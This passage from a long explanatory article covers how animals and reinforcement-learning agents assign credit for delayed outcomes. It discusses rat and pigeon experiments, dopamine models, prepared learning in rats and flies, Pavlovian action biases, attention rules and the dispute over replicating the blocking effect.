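This method avoids the problem in the two-state chain because its late signal is the error from the old event, whereas the delayed rule used the error from a later one. In the game experiments, only the part of the agent that chose actions learned from late errors, while the agent learned its value estimates in the ordinary way. The designers also had to know the delay, whereas a rat in a new chamber doesn't know it.

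### Pigeons, rats and late food

Delay also slows learning in animals. In 1948 the psychologist G. Robert Grice trained rats to choose between black and white alleys, and found that they learned much more slowly when the food came a few seconds after the choice. Rats did better when they ate in a box of the same colour as the correct alley, which let them link that colour to the food as they ate.

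Longer gaps are not hopeless. Kennon Lattal and Suzanne Gleeson showed in 1990 that untrained rats would learn to press a lever, and pigeons to peck a key, when food came 30 seconds later with no signal in between. Free-moving animals have plenty of time in such an experiment to do other things without pressing, which is the varied experience that the worked example needed. (Rats can also link a taste to an illness that begins hours later, but that depends on an inherited bias about causes.)

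Skinner's 1948 report on pigeons is the usual example of recency leading animals to the wrong cause. The birds got food at regular intervals whatever they did, and six of the eight developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner called this "superstition" because each bird behaved as if its act produced the food.

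Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Early in the interval, when food was not due, the birds spent their time on activities such as turning and pacing. As the time for food approached, they pecked. The birds behaved much more alike than they would have if each had learned whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. Early in training, they usually had their heads in the feeder opening when food arrived. Pecking took over later even though it had seldom come just before food, which crediting the latest act cannot explain. Staddon and Simmelhag thought the expectation of food brought out pecking by itself, much as it makes a dog salivate.

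Some acts appear whenever an animal expects food, so a stereotyped act before free food is weak evidence that the animal credits the act with producing the food. The result doesn't rule out that animals sometimes credit an accidental act.

Rescorla's shock experiments show another limit. His first two groups of rats received the same number of shocks during the tone on average. If the rats had credited only recent events, both groups would have feared the tone equally, but they did not. The Rescorla–Wagner rule accounts for this by letting the chamber compete with the tone for credit. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, note that other researchers contest this explanation, and there is still no agreed measure of contingency that predicts how animals behave.

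### The dispute over dopamine

Researchers now test these ideas mainly by studying dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Dopamine neurons fire in response to an unexpected reward, and as an animal learns, they begin to fire in response to the cue instead. This closely resembles the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, which works forwards from cue to reward. The rival view is that animals learn backwards from reward to cue.

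Burke and colleagues take the backward view. Their mice needed fewer rewards to learn when trials were further apart, taking 176 trials with 30 seconds between them and about 17 with 300 seconds. For gaps between 30 seconds and ten minutes, the amount learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so the total time needed to learn stayed the same. This rule failed when trials were an hour apart, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

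They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Mice that got only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned no faster per trial than mice with 50. This was also true when they spent another 55 minutes in the apparatus afterwards.
- Extra tones without reward between widely spaced trials didn't slow learning.
- Unannounced chocolate milk between widely spaced sugar-water trials slowed it only a little, to 12 trials. If the time between rewards of any kind had set the pace, the mice would have needed about 27.

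Surprisingly, mice needed about as many tones to learn when only half of the tones led to sugar water as when all of them did. With the tones still a minute apart, they learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. Two of the ten mice in this group never learned to lick in anticipation, and the other eight licked less than half as much as mice rewarded every time. But the dopamine response to the tone was about as large as usual, even in the two that never learned to lick.

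Burke and colleagues explain the rule with a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). At each reward, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue comes before reward. Bayes' rule turns this into the more useful forward prediction:

P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The animal updates the two rates on the right, P(reward) and P(cue), all the time, but updates P(cue given reward) only when a reward arrives. For the formula to make sense, all three should cover the same stretch of the past. An animal rewarded every minute updates P(cue given reward) 60 times in an hour, while one rewarded every ten minutes updates it six times, so each of those six updates must count ten times as much.

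When the researchers fitted several models to the licking data, a standard temporal-difference model did far worse than ANCCR. A modified version whose step size grew with the time between rewards came much closer. On the usual statistical score, it had about one-sixteenth of ANCCR's support, a clear but not overwhelming disadvantage. But unlike the mice, it needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart. The researchers also had to add the scaling by hand, since a model that updates at every moment has no obvious reason to learn more from rarer rewards.

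*Publisher Correction* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) lists only one change to the published figures. The change, made in August, realigned misplaced plots of licking in one panel about the mice with an hour between trials.

Qian and colleagues tested the backward view differently, by training 30 thirsty mice with odours. Odour A came on 40% of trials and was followed by water three times out of four. Odour B came on 20% and was never followed by water. The remaining trials were blank. The mice were then split into three groups. The first group continued as before. The second also got water on the blank trials, three times out of four, with no warning. The third got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

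The extra water reduced the contingency of odour A equally in both groups that received it:

| Group | Chance of water with A | Chance without A | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unannounced extra water | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Announced extra water | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Looking back from the water doesn't distinguish the groups either, since odour A preceded half of all the water in both. But mice given unannounced water licked less after odour A, while those given announced water did not. Fullness doesn't explain the difference, because both groups got the same amount of water. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply with unannounced water and less sharply with announced water, so it didn't match the licking perfectly.

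Temporal-difference learning can explain this by how much reward the mouse expects just before the odour, V(before). No reward arrives as odour A appears, so the error at that point is γ × V(after) − V(before). If water can come at any moment, V(before) is already high, so the odour is less of an improvement. If an odour always comes before the water, the water is never due immediately, so V(before) rises only slightly.

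The explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials. Versions that ignored this time, or that assumed the mouse could time it perfectly, gave the wrong pattern. The best version assumed that the mouse gradually became more confident that the next trial was about to start. Consistent with this, mice that got unannounced water stopped licking when they smelled odour B, which meant no water for a while, and then slowly started again. Qian and colleagues chose this representation by hand, but a neural network they trained only to predict reward developed a similar one.

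They also ran ANCCR with 21,000 combinations of settings. None reproduced the difference between the two kinds of extra water, because the model subtracts the average rate of events and those rates hardly differed.

Each model does well on the experiment its supporters ran. Burke and colleagues measured how fast mice learn a new link, while Qian and colleagues measured where responding settles after a change and didn't model how fast it gets there. A temporal-difference model with a good representation of waiting, and a step size that depends on the spacing of rewards, might account for most of both sets of results, but it would still need an explanation of why spacing matters. ANCCR provides one, but it makes a wrong prediction about announced rewards that looks hard to fix by adjusting its settings.

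Several experiments could help decide between them. Qian and colleagues' model predicts that bringing odour C closer to its water would weaken the response to odour A, because expected water would be discounted less just before an odour. ANCCR should predict little change, because the rates of events would stay almost the same. Another experiment could give mice extra sugar water, announced or unannounced, while they learn a new tone. If the time between rewards sets the speed of learning, announced and unannounced water should slow it about equally.

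Missing rewards already provide some evidence. In standard temporal-difference models, a mouse that has learned to expect reward after a tone should show a dip in dopamine as soon as a reward fails to come. Burke and colleagues found that the response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip only after about 107. ANCCR predicts this order. Burke and colleagues accept that a temporal-difference model could also produce it if changed so that the animal learns that a reward is coming before it learns when.

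### Judging an action by its outcome

Artificial agents can look backwards too, without using time as a guide at all. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), by Harutyunyan and colleagues, compares two probabilities: how likely the agent was to take an action, and how likely it is to have taken that action given what happened later. Leaving out discounting and any immediate reward,

value of an action = average of (probability given the outcome / probability under the policy) × reward

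where the average covers all episodes from that state. In the chamber without a lamp, the rat presses in half of its episodes and gets food in exactly those. Given food, the probability that it pressed is 1, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. The average reward is 0.5, which makes pressing worth 1 and not pressing worth 0. The rat groomed in half of the episodes with food, as it does in general, so the ratio for grooming is 1. Grooming and sitting still are both worth 0.5. The ten-step delay has no effect on any of this.

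The agent can also update every action it might have taken, not just the one it took. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, points out that this would be useful where trying an action is dangerous or expensive.

However, the agent has to learn the hindsight probabilities, and they change whenever its policy does. Suppose the rat starts grooming in 80% of episodes instead of 50%. Grooming still does nothing, so the true hindsight probability is also 80% and the ratio should stay at 1. If the rat's estimate is still 50%, the ratio becomes 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and grooming seems to make food less likely.

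*Hindsight Credit Assignment* tested the method on small tasks designed to show its strengths. In one, called Delayed Effect, the agent's first action decides whether it gets a good or a bad reward at the end. The states in between look the same either way and give random rewards. A learner that favours recent actions is at a disadvantage here, because the most distant action is the most relevant. In another, called Shortcut, the agent moves along a row of states and receives a penalty at every step, but one of its actions takes it straight to the end. Recency should be a fairly good guide in this task, because a wrong choice brings an immediate penalty and most of the later penalties also depend on later choices.

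Schubert repeated both tasks, averaging over 1,000 runs. Hindsight was slightly better on Delayed Effect. On Shortcut, contrary to the original report, an ordinary method that Schubert calls "time-based" was slightly better throughout training. Schubert set γ to 1, so this method gave each action equal credit for everything that followed and did not favour recent actions. Its result on Shortcut therefore doesn't show that time is the better guide when actions take effect quickly.

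A slow estimate of the hindsight probabilities explains the result better. When Schubert supplied the exact probabilities, the hindsight method clearly beat the ordinary one on every task, including a small version of the video game Pong. Alipov and colleagues' idea of building the current policy into the estimate also helped the estimate keep up as the agent's behaviour changed.

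## Inherited expectations about what causes what

A rat that eats something poisonous may not feel sick until hours later. If it linked the sickness to whatever happened just before, such as a noise or a nap, it would eat the poison again. Rats mostly avoid this mistake because they are quick to link sickness to tastes and slow to link it to anything else. Psychologists call this inherited readiness to learn some links faster than others "prepared learning". Martin Seligman introduced the idea in 1970. *Ecological Learning Theory* explains that he proposed placing every kind of learning on a scale of preparedness.

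### Bright, noisy water

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats flavoured water from a spout. Every lick also set off a flashing light and a clicking noise, so the taste, light and noise always came together. Some rats then became ill, from either X-rays or lithium chloride, a toxic salt that also gave the water its taste. Others got electric shocks instead.

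Afterwards, Garcia and Koelling tested the cues separately. The rats could drink flavoured water without the light and noise, or plain water with them.

| What the rats had suffered | Flavoured water | Plain water with light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Avoided it | Drank it |
| Shock | Drank it | Avoided it |

Several journals rejected the paper. According to Garcia (1981), one reviewer complained that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. His team repeated the experiment with hungry rats and food pellets, using pellet size as the alternative to taste. Shocked rats avoided the size and ill rats avoided the taste, so the result did not depend on lights, noises or water.

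A historical review, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later studies added. Shocks might make a rat nervous of any light or noise, and illness might make it wary of any unusual taste, even if it hadn't learned to link those cues with the shock or illness. To rule this out, experimenters need a control group of rats that get the same shocks or illness at times unrelated to the cues.

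Adult rats might also have learned from experience that stomach trouble follows food. In 1982, Gemberling and Domjan tested this with one-day-old rats, using the texture of the floor instead of light and noise. The pups showed the same crossed pattern, so experience is unlikely to explain it.

### Why one learning rate is not enough

The usual form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this pattern, because it multiplies the cue's salience, α, by a number for the outcome, β. Suppose α is 0.8 for the taste and 0.4 for the light and noise, while β is 0.5 for illness and 0.25 for shock. After the first illness, the taste gains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the light and noise gain 0.2. After the first shock, the taste gains 0.2 and the light and noise gain 0.1, so the taste gains twice as much in both cases.

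Changing β speeds up or slows down learning about both cues equally. Raising α for the light and noise enough to give them a stronger association than the taste after shock would do the same after illness, so no values of α and β can make the taste the stronger cue after illness but the weaker one after shock.

The solution is to have a separate rate for each pair of cue and outcome:

change in V = rate(cue, outcome) × (R − sum of V)

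Suppose the rate is 0.4 for taste with illness and for light and noise with shock, and 0.02 for the other two pairs. With R = 1, three illnesses bring the taste to about 0.77 and the light and noise to only 0.04. Three shocks instead bring the light and noise to about 0.77 and the taste to only 0.04.

The low rate isn't zero, so a rat could still learn that a light signals illness with enough evidence. But it would need 76 illnesses to learn as much about the light and noise alone as it learns about a taste alone from three. Learning about some cues more slowly than others is the same gamble as favouring some rules over others before seeing any data. It spares the rat many poisonings if tastes really are the better guide.

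### Links across several hours

Rats can learn to avoid a taste even when the illness starts four to six hours later. An ordinary fading trace can't last that long. If it halves every ten seconds, it halves 360 times in an hour, leaving effectively nothing. If the trace for tastes halved every three hours, a taste six hours before the illness would still get a quarter of the credit it would get if the illness followed immediately.

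Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, argue that evolution adjusts both which kinds of events an animal links and how far apart in time they can be. A long memory trace for tastes adds only a few possible causes of sickness, because a rat rarely eats more than a few new foods in an afternoon. If every event left a long trace, a sick rat would have hours of sights and sounds to sort through.

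In experiments the psychologist Sam Revusky published in 1971, rats that drank a second flavour during the delay before illness developed a weaker aversion to the first. Sights and sounds interfere little with this learning, but rats can partly associate the illness with another taste. So the inherited bias determines which events compete as possible causes, and their order and timing still affect the outcome.

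### Evolving a bias in the laboratory

The rats' bias fits the usual causes of illness in nature, which suggests that natural selection produced it. To see selection produce such a bias, researchers used fruit flies, which breed quickly enough to evolve during an experiment. In this method, called experimental evolution, researchers design an environment and the animals' success in it determines which ones reproduce, whereas in ordinary breeding a breeder picks them (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015, *Experimental Evolution and Economics*).

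Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, first used the method to improve learning in general. Their flies could lay eggs on two kinds of food, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Hours later the quinine was gone, but flies that still avoided that food were more likely to pass on their genes. From about the 15th of 51 generations, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the food.

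Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, extended this to two types of cue. The two egg-laying sites differed in both colour and odour, and a fly's experience with quinine could teach it to avoid either. They varied how reliably each cue showed which site to avoid. A biologist's blog post, *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), describes four artificial worlds, each with ten populations of flies:

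| World | Colour | Odour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always reliable | Half as reliable |
| 2 | Half as reliable | Always reliable |
| 3 | Always reliable | Always reliable |
| 4 | Half as reliable | Half as reliable |

If a cue is right only half the time in a choice between two sites, following it is no better than tossing a coin.

After 40 generations, flies from the world where only odour was reliable had become more sensitive to the link between quinine and odour, and less sensitive to the link between quinine and colour. Flies from the world where only colour was reliable had changed in the opposite direction. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that the model had predicted both results.

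### When a prepared learner does better

A simple example shows why the bias was useful. Suppose a fly finds quinine in a blue dish that smells of banana, and then has to choose between two dishes without tasting them. In its world, odour is always reliable and colour is right half the time. A fly that avoids the banana smell always chooses correctly, while one that avoids blue is right 50% of the time. A fly that trusts both cues equally, and guesses when they disagree, is right 75% of the time, because the cues agree half the time and half of its guesses are correct.

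After one encounter with quinine, the fly cannot tell whether to trust colour or odour, because the bad dish was both blue and banana-scented. But flies that happen to favour odour leave more offspring, so over many generations the population can acquire a preference that no single fly had enough evidence to learn. If both cues were always reliable, this preference would bring no advantage, since all three flies would choose correctly.

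Learning isn't always better than an inherited preference, though. If the same dish is safe in 90% of generations, a fly born preferring it is right 90% of the time. A fly that relies on its own experience does worse if that experience is right only 80% of the time. If the safe dish changes at random from one generation to the next, the inherited preference is right half the time, and the fly that learns does much better.

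Dunlap had tested this trade-off earlier in flies, over 30 generations. Her dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that whether learning evolved depended on the combination of how reliable experience was and how often the best action stayed the same. Some preferences in nature also need no learning. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) gives the example of fruit flies that prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a chemical in citrus, without previous experience of it. This preference helps protect the eggs from parasitic wasps.

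Learning can also have drawbacks of its own. Burnham and colleagues cite a later experiment in which flies that had evolved to learn better competed less successfully with other flies for survival. Prepared learning is therefore most useful when the best action changes too often for a fixed preference to work, but one kind of cue remains more reliable than the others.

Selection for learning doesn't always produce such a narrow bias. *Data from: Selection for associative learning of color stimuli* (2018) reports that breeding parasitic wasps for their ability to learn about colours also changed their learning with other cues and rewards. In *Transcriptomics of learning*, Iturralde (2018) found that flies that had evolved to learn better when choosing where to lay eggs also learned better about odours in a maze.

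These results are compatible with Dunlap and Stephens's. Selection for good colour learning doesn't penalise good odour learning, so flies can respond to it by becoming better at learning in general. In two of Dunlap and Stephens's worlds, though, one cue was reliable and the other was misleading half the time, so a fly that learned equally well about both would often make the wrong choice. Further tests on the evolved flies will be difficult because the team lost its evolved populations when the laboratory shut during the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory.

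### When the bias points the wrong way

A bias towards one kind of cue makes the others harder to learn. *“Prepared learning” in bats* gives an example from *Glossophaga soricina*, a nectar-drinking bat. Flowers stay where they are, and the bats learn the location of food almost instantly. But when Stich and Winter rewarded them for choosing one of two very different shapes, and swapped their positions, the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to get 85% right. The side each shape was on kept distracting them. In a new room, they no longer chose the correct shape.

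Natterer's bats catch insects, which move around, and seem to have the opposite problem. The biologist Björn Siemers watched one slip into a round bowl of mealworms by accident and come back for more. When he later offered it an empty round bowl and a square bowl containing about 250 live mealworms, it attacked the round bowl 20 times and the square one twice. In a later study, four more bats also easily learned to go by shape. Unlike the fly experiments, this comparison can't separate what the bats inherited from what they had learned while feeding.

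### Food that runs away

Animals also inherit expectations about what to do. Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that an animal in danger could die before it learned to escape by trial and error, so it must have built-in defences such as fleeing or freezing. Food also triggers its own set of actions, starting with moving towards it, which usually helps the animal get the food.

In *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986), Wayne Hershberger described an apparatus he had built to reverse the usual effect of walking towards food. A food cup moved in the same direction as a chick but twice as far, so each step towards the cup widened the gap by one step, and each step away narrowed it by the same amount. The chicks had to walk away from the food to get it, but they persistently chased it and largely failed to learn.

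Keller and Marian Breland had seen something similar in animals they trained for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe a raccoon that learned to put a coin in a box for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it held on to them and rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, as raccoons do when handling food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after some weeks they began dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually, pigs took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet.

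This behaviour delayed the food, so learning from reward should have eliminated it. The Brelands first suspected that the animals weren't hungry enough, but one pig got worse even when they made it much hungrier. They called the problem instinctive drift because the learned behaviour had drifted towards the animal's natural ways of handling food.

### A push towards acting

One way to explain these failures is that an animal can learn correctly what each action brings and still choose the wrong one. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) describe this with a model in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*. Leaving out a constant tendency to act and some randomness in choice, it is:

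W(go) = Q(go) + π × V

W(no-go) = Q(no-go)

Q is the reward the learner expects from each option, either acting ("go") or holding still ("no-go"). V is the reward it expects in that situation, averaged over whatever it does there. π (pi) sets the strength of the bias. The learner favours the option with the higher W. The bias pushes it to act when V is positive and to hold still when V is negative, as when a loss or shock threatens.

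In one experiment, people learned by trial and error whether to press a button for each of four abstract pictures. With two of the pictures, they could win money, and with the other two, they could avoid losing it. In each pair, pressing was correct for one picture and not pressing was correct for the other. The correct choice led to the better result 80% of the time, and the wrong choice did so 20% of the time.

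Suppose a learner has correctly worked out all of these chances, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If it has pressed the button half the time so far, V is 0.5 for the pictures with a possible win and −0.5 for those with a possible loss. With π = 1.5, the scores are:

| What the picture requires | Q(go) | Q(no-go) | W(go) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.55 | Press (right) |
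| Hold still to win | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Press (wrong) |
| Press to avoid a loss | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.95 | Hold still (wrong) |
| Hold still to avoid a loss | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.55 | Hold still (right) |

In the second row, the learned score for holding still is 0.8, four times the 0.2 for pressing, but the push of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 raises the score for pressing to 0.95, which is higher than the score for holding still.

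More practice doesn't solve the problem. When the learner holds still, it wins more often, so V rises and the push to press gets stronger, and when it presses, it wins less often, so V falls and the push weakens. A learner that always took the higher-scoring option would end up with V hovering around 0.4, where both options score 0.8. It would press about two-thirds of the time and win only half as often as it could.

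The people in the experiment made the errors the model predicts. They were much better at learning to press for a reward than to hold still for one, and much better at learning to hold still to avoid a loss than to press to avoid one. The model could also explain the behaviour of the Brelands' hungry pig, if "go" stands for rooting and tossing. Food is worth more to a hungrier animal, so V is higher and the push towards its usual food-handling actions is stronger.

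### Lowering the bias when actions matter

A learner could reduce these mistakes by lowering π when it finds that its actions make a difference. At π = 0.5, the score for pressing in the second row is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the learner holds still. It still does so when V reaches its maximum of 0.8, because the score for pressing rises only to 0.6.

Dorfman and Gershman (2019) propose that people adjust the bias in roughly this way. In *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, they describe two ways to predict reward, one using only the situation, as V does, and the other using both the situation and the action, as Q does. They propose that the brain gives more influence to whichever has been predicting better.

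If rewards come regardless of what a person does, a prediction that ignores actions does better, just as a learner predicts food better by ignoring an irrelevant tone. If actions do affect rewards, a prediction that includes them does better in the long run. Consistent with this, Dorfman and Gershman found that people had a stronger bias towards acting for reward when they had less control over the rewards.

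The account explains when a learner should rely on V, but not why a high V should make it act instead of holding still. That link probably exists because animals usually have to approach food to get it. The chicks also show that control doesn't always reduce the bias. Their movements completely determined how close the food came, yet they kept running at it. The bias may have persisted because it kept them from walking away often enough to learn that this worked.

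## Ignoring cues that were useless before

Animals also acquire biases during their own lives. Suppose a lamp in a rat's chamber has been switching on and off at random for days. A rat that has learned to ignore it has fewer cues to sort through when food starts to depend on something new. But if food starts to depend on the lamp, the same rat will be slow to notice.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this bias because it gives each cue a fixed α. Two later theories let α change with experience. They treat α as the attention an animal pays to a cue, which determines how fast the animal learns about that cue.

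### Two rules for attention

In 1975 the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals attend to whichever cue predicts best. Eatherington and Haselgrove (2022), in *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness*, set out his rule, which gives each cue its own prediction error:

change in V = α × β × (R − V)

α rises if |R − V| is smaller than |R − V(rest)|, and falls otherwise

V(rest) is the summed strength of the other cues present, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of each error counts. The more the two errors differ in size, the more α changes.

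John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall argued in 1980 that an animal gains little by attending to a cue whose consequences it already knows. *The ecology of human fear* gives their rule:

α on the next trial = |R − sum of V|

Attention is therefore high after a surprise and low when everything happens as expected.

Suppose a rat has already half learned that a click signals food, so the click has a V of 0.5. A lamp now comes on with every click. It has a V of 0, and both cues start with an α of 0.5. Food follows three times and then fails to come. Let β be 0.5, and let Mackintosh's α change by a fifth of the difference between the two errors. For the Pearce–Hall rule, let α multiply the shared prediction error, a combination that Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, calls a hybrid. Attention after each trial is then:

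| Trial | Mackintosh: click | Mackintosh: lamp | Pearce–Hall: both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1. Food | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2. Food | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3. Food | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4. No food | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

On the first trial, the click's own error is 0.5 and the lamp's is 1, so under Mackintosh's rule attention to the click rises by 0.1 and attention to the lamp falls by 0.1. Under the Pearce–Hall rule, both cues were present for the same error of 0.5, so both get an α of 0.5.

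The rules disagree most about a cue that has become reliable. After trial 3, a rat following Mackintosh's rule would quickly learn something new about the click, while one following the Pearce–Hall rule would learn slowly about either cue. When the food then fails to arrive, Mackintosh's rule reduces attention to the click, which had predicted food more strongly than the other cue, while the Pearce–Hall rule sharply raises attention to both.

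Both rules have some support. Eatherington and Haselgrove describe an experiment in which people saw pairs of nonsense words and guessed which of two sounds would follow. Only one word in each pair was informative, and people came to look longer at it, as Mackintosh's rule predicts. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* suggests that the two rules may describe separate processes, in which case an animal could use both.

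*Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* reports something similar in the brain. Levels of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, dipped when animals smelled an odour that was a signal either to respond or to hold back. The dips grew for both odours, then stayed large for the "respond" odour but shrank for the "hold back" odour. A model combining the two kinds of attention reproduced this pattern.

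Eatherington and Haselgrove's own experiments suggest that Mackintosh's rule is incomplete. In the first experiment, 18 people searched groups of three letters for a target. One of the other two letters always appeared with a particular target, while the third appeared equally often with either target. People learned which letters went together, but they looked no longer at the informative letter than at the uninformative one. Across three experiments, people developed a preference for the informative letter only when they saw it and responded before the target appeared.

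### Blocking

Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, gives the details of Kamin's blocking experiment. The rats were pressing a bar for food when the cues and shocks came:

| Group | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Suppression ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 16 trials: noise, then shock | 8 trials: noise and light, then shock | 0.45 |
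| Control | None | 8 trials: noise and light, then shock | About 0.05 |

The suppression ratio is the number of presses during the light divided by the total number during the light and an equal period before it. A rat that ignores the light scores 0.5, and one that stops pressing during the light scores 0. Both groups had seen the light followed by a shock eight times, but only the control group showed much fear of the light.

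The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this without any change in attention, as it did for the click and the light earlier. If α × β is 0.2 for each cue, the noise reaches a V of 0.97 by the end of stage 1, so the light gains only 0.014 over the next eight trials, compared with 0.49 in the control group.

Mackintosh's rule explains blocking by a loss of attention to the light, because the noise predicts the shock better. On the first trial with both cues, this loss hasn't happened yet, and each cue has its own error, so the animal should learn as much about the light as it would if the light were presented alone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule instead predicts blocking from that first trial.

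*The fate of redundant cues* discusses the redundancy effect, which is hard to explain with either the Rescorla–Wagner rule or Mackintosh's rule. Animals respond more to a blocked cue than to one that appeared equally often with and without food, alongside other cues that predicted which would happen. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the reverse, because the second cue should keep some strength and the blocked cue should have almost none. Mackintosh's rule helps by giving each cue its own error, but it also predicts that the blocked cue should lose attention to its better partner.

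Blocking saves an animal from learning the same thing twice, but leaves it without a spare cue. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a tree. In another season the tree also has a smell, but the squirrel already has the shape to go by. If it later meets the smell with no tree in sight, it doesn't follow it. (Artificial neural networks can also neglect a new cue when they already have one that works.)

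### Fifteen failures to find it

Psychologists long treated blocking as one of the most dependable results in the field. In 2016, however, Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* that they had found no significant effect in any of 15 experiments with mice and rats. They had set out to establish a reliable procedure for studying blocking and had closely followed published experiments.

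The control animals also had a first stage, in which a different cue signalled the outcome. This comparison is stricter than Kamin's because both groups are used to the shock or food by the time the two cues appear together. The last experiment was an exact replication of a published study, with 60 rats and a plan registered in advance. It showed no sign of blocking.

Maes and colleagues pooled all 15 experiments and calculated a Bayes factor of 0.13, so the results were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. They accept that blocking exists but think the literature makes it look easier to produce than it is, perhaps because journals prefer to publish successes.

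Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, both cues were sounds. An animal may hear two sounds together as a single new sound, so what it learned about the first carries over poorly, the outcome surprises it again, and it learns about the second. In three more experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the test cue, which left little responding for blocking to reduce. That left two experiments, both with mice.

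Mice do show blocking, according to *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, but training with a visual cue has to continue long after the animal's response levels off. Soto points out that neither of the two remaining experiments was designed to meet this condition.

Seraganian adds that Maes and colleagues averaged results over as many as ten test trials, whereas Kamin used one. No shock or food follows the cue during the test trials, so both groups gradually stop responding and any difference between them shrinks.

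Maes, Krypotos and Boddez stood by their results in their reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising*. According to Seraganian, they argued that there is no good reason to expect less blocking between two sounds. Soto himself acknowledges that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested that prediction directly, and that some earlier studies had found blocking with two sounds.

The experiment with 60 rats is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it is one of the three in which control animals barely responded to the test cue. Maes and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the six experiments without such problems, and the results were still five times as likely if blocking was absent as if it was present. But five of those six used two sounds, so the analysis doesn't resolve Soto's objection. Blocking is probably real but less general than textbooks imply. Comparing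 two sounds with a sound and a light, using the same procedure, would show whether Soto's explanation for this is right.

### Cues that once meant nothing

An animal can also learn to ignore a cue before anything important happens. Robert Lubow and A. U. Moore reported in 1959 that sheep and goats were slower to learn that a cue signalled a shock if they had already encountered the cue several times without consequence. Psychologists call this latent inhibition.

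The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain why animals ignore cues that were useless before. The animal expects no outcome after such a cue and none occurs, so the prediction error is zero and the cue's associative strength, V, stays at zero, the same as for a new cue.

The Pearce–Hall rule explains it easily, because attention falls when nothing surprising happens. In the version Cesarano uses, attention changes gradually:

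new α = η × |latest prediction error| + (1 − η) × old α

Suppose η (eta) is 0.3 and a lamp with an α of 0.5 comes on ten times without consequence. Its α drops to about 0.014. With β at 0.5, the first pairing with food then adds only 0.007 to the lamp's V, compared with 0.25 for a new lamp. But the unexpected food raises the rat's attention to the lamp again, so the second pairing adds 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the new lamp. This leaves the rat a little more than one trial behind.

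Mackintosh's rule counts a tie against a cue. A lamp that predicts nothing does no better than the rest of the chamber, so it loses attention. (This needs some addition to the version in the worked example, where a tie changes nothing.)

Changes in attention may not fully explain latent inhibition. The effect is usually weaker if the animal first meets the cue in one place and then learns about it in another, and neither rule predicts this unless the place itself affects attention. This limit is useful to the animal, because a sound that is irrelevant at home could matter elsewhere.

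### Learning which kind of cue matters

The most direct measure of this shortcut is the test with coloured lines that Pearce and Bouton describe. Animals first learn that colour signals food, then see lines with new colours and orientations. Psychologists call the change an intradimensional shift if colour still signals food, and an extradimensional shift if orientation now does. According to *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals*, an extradimensional shift requires an animal to overcome an attentional bias it has acquired.

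Every cue is new, so the animal has no old associations to help or mislead it, whereas in a reversal it would. Mackintosh's α applies to a single cue, such as red. His learning rule therefore needs to be extended to let attention spread to other colours if it is to explain why a new colour rule is learned faster.

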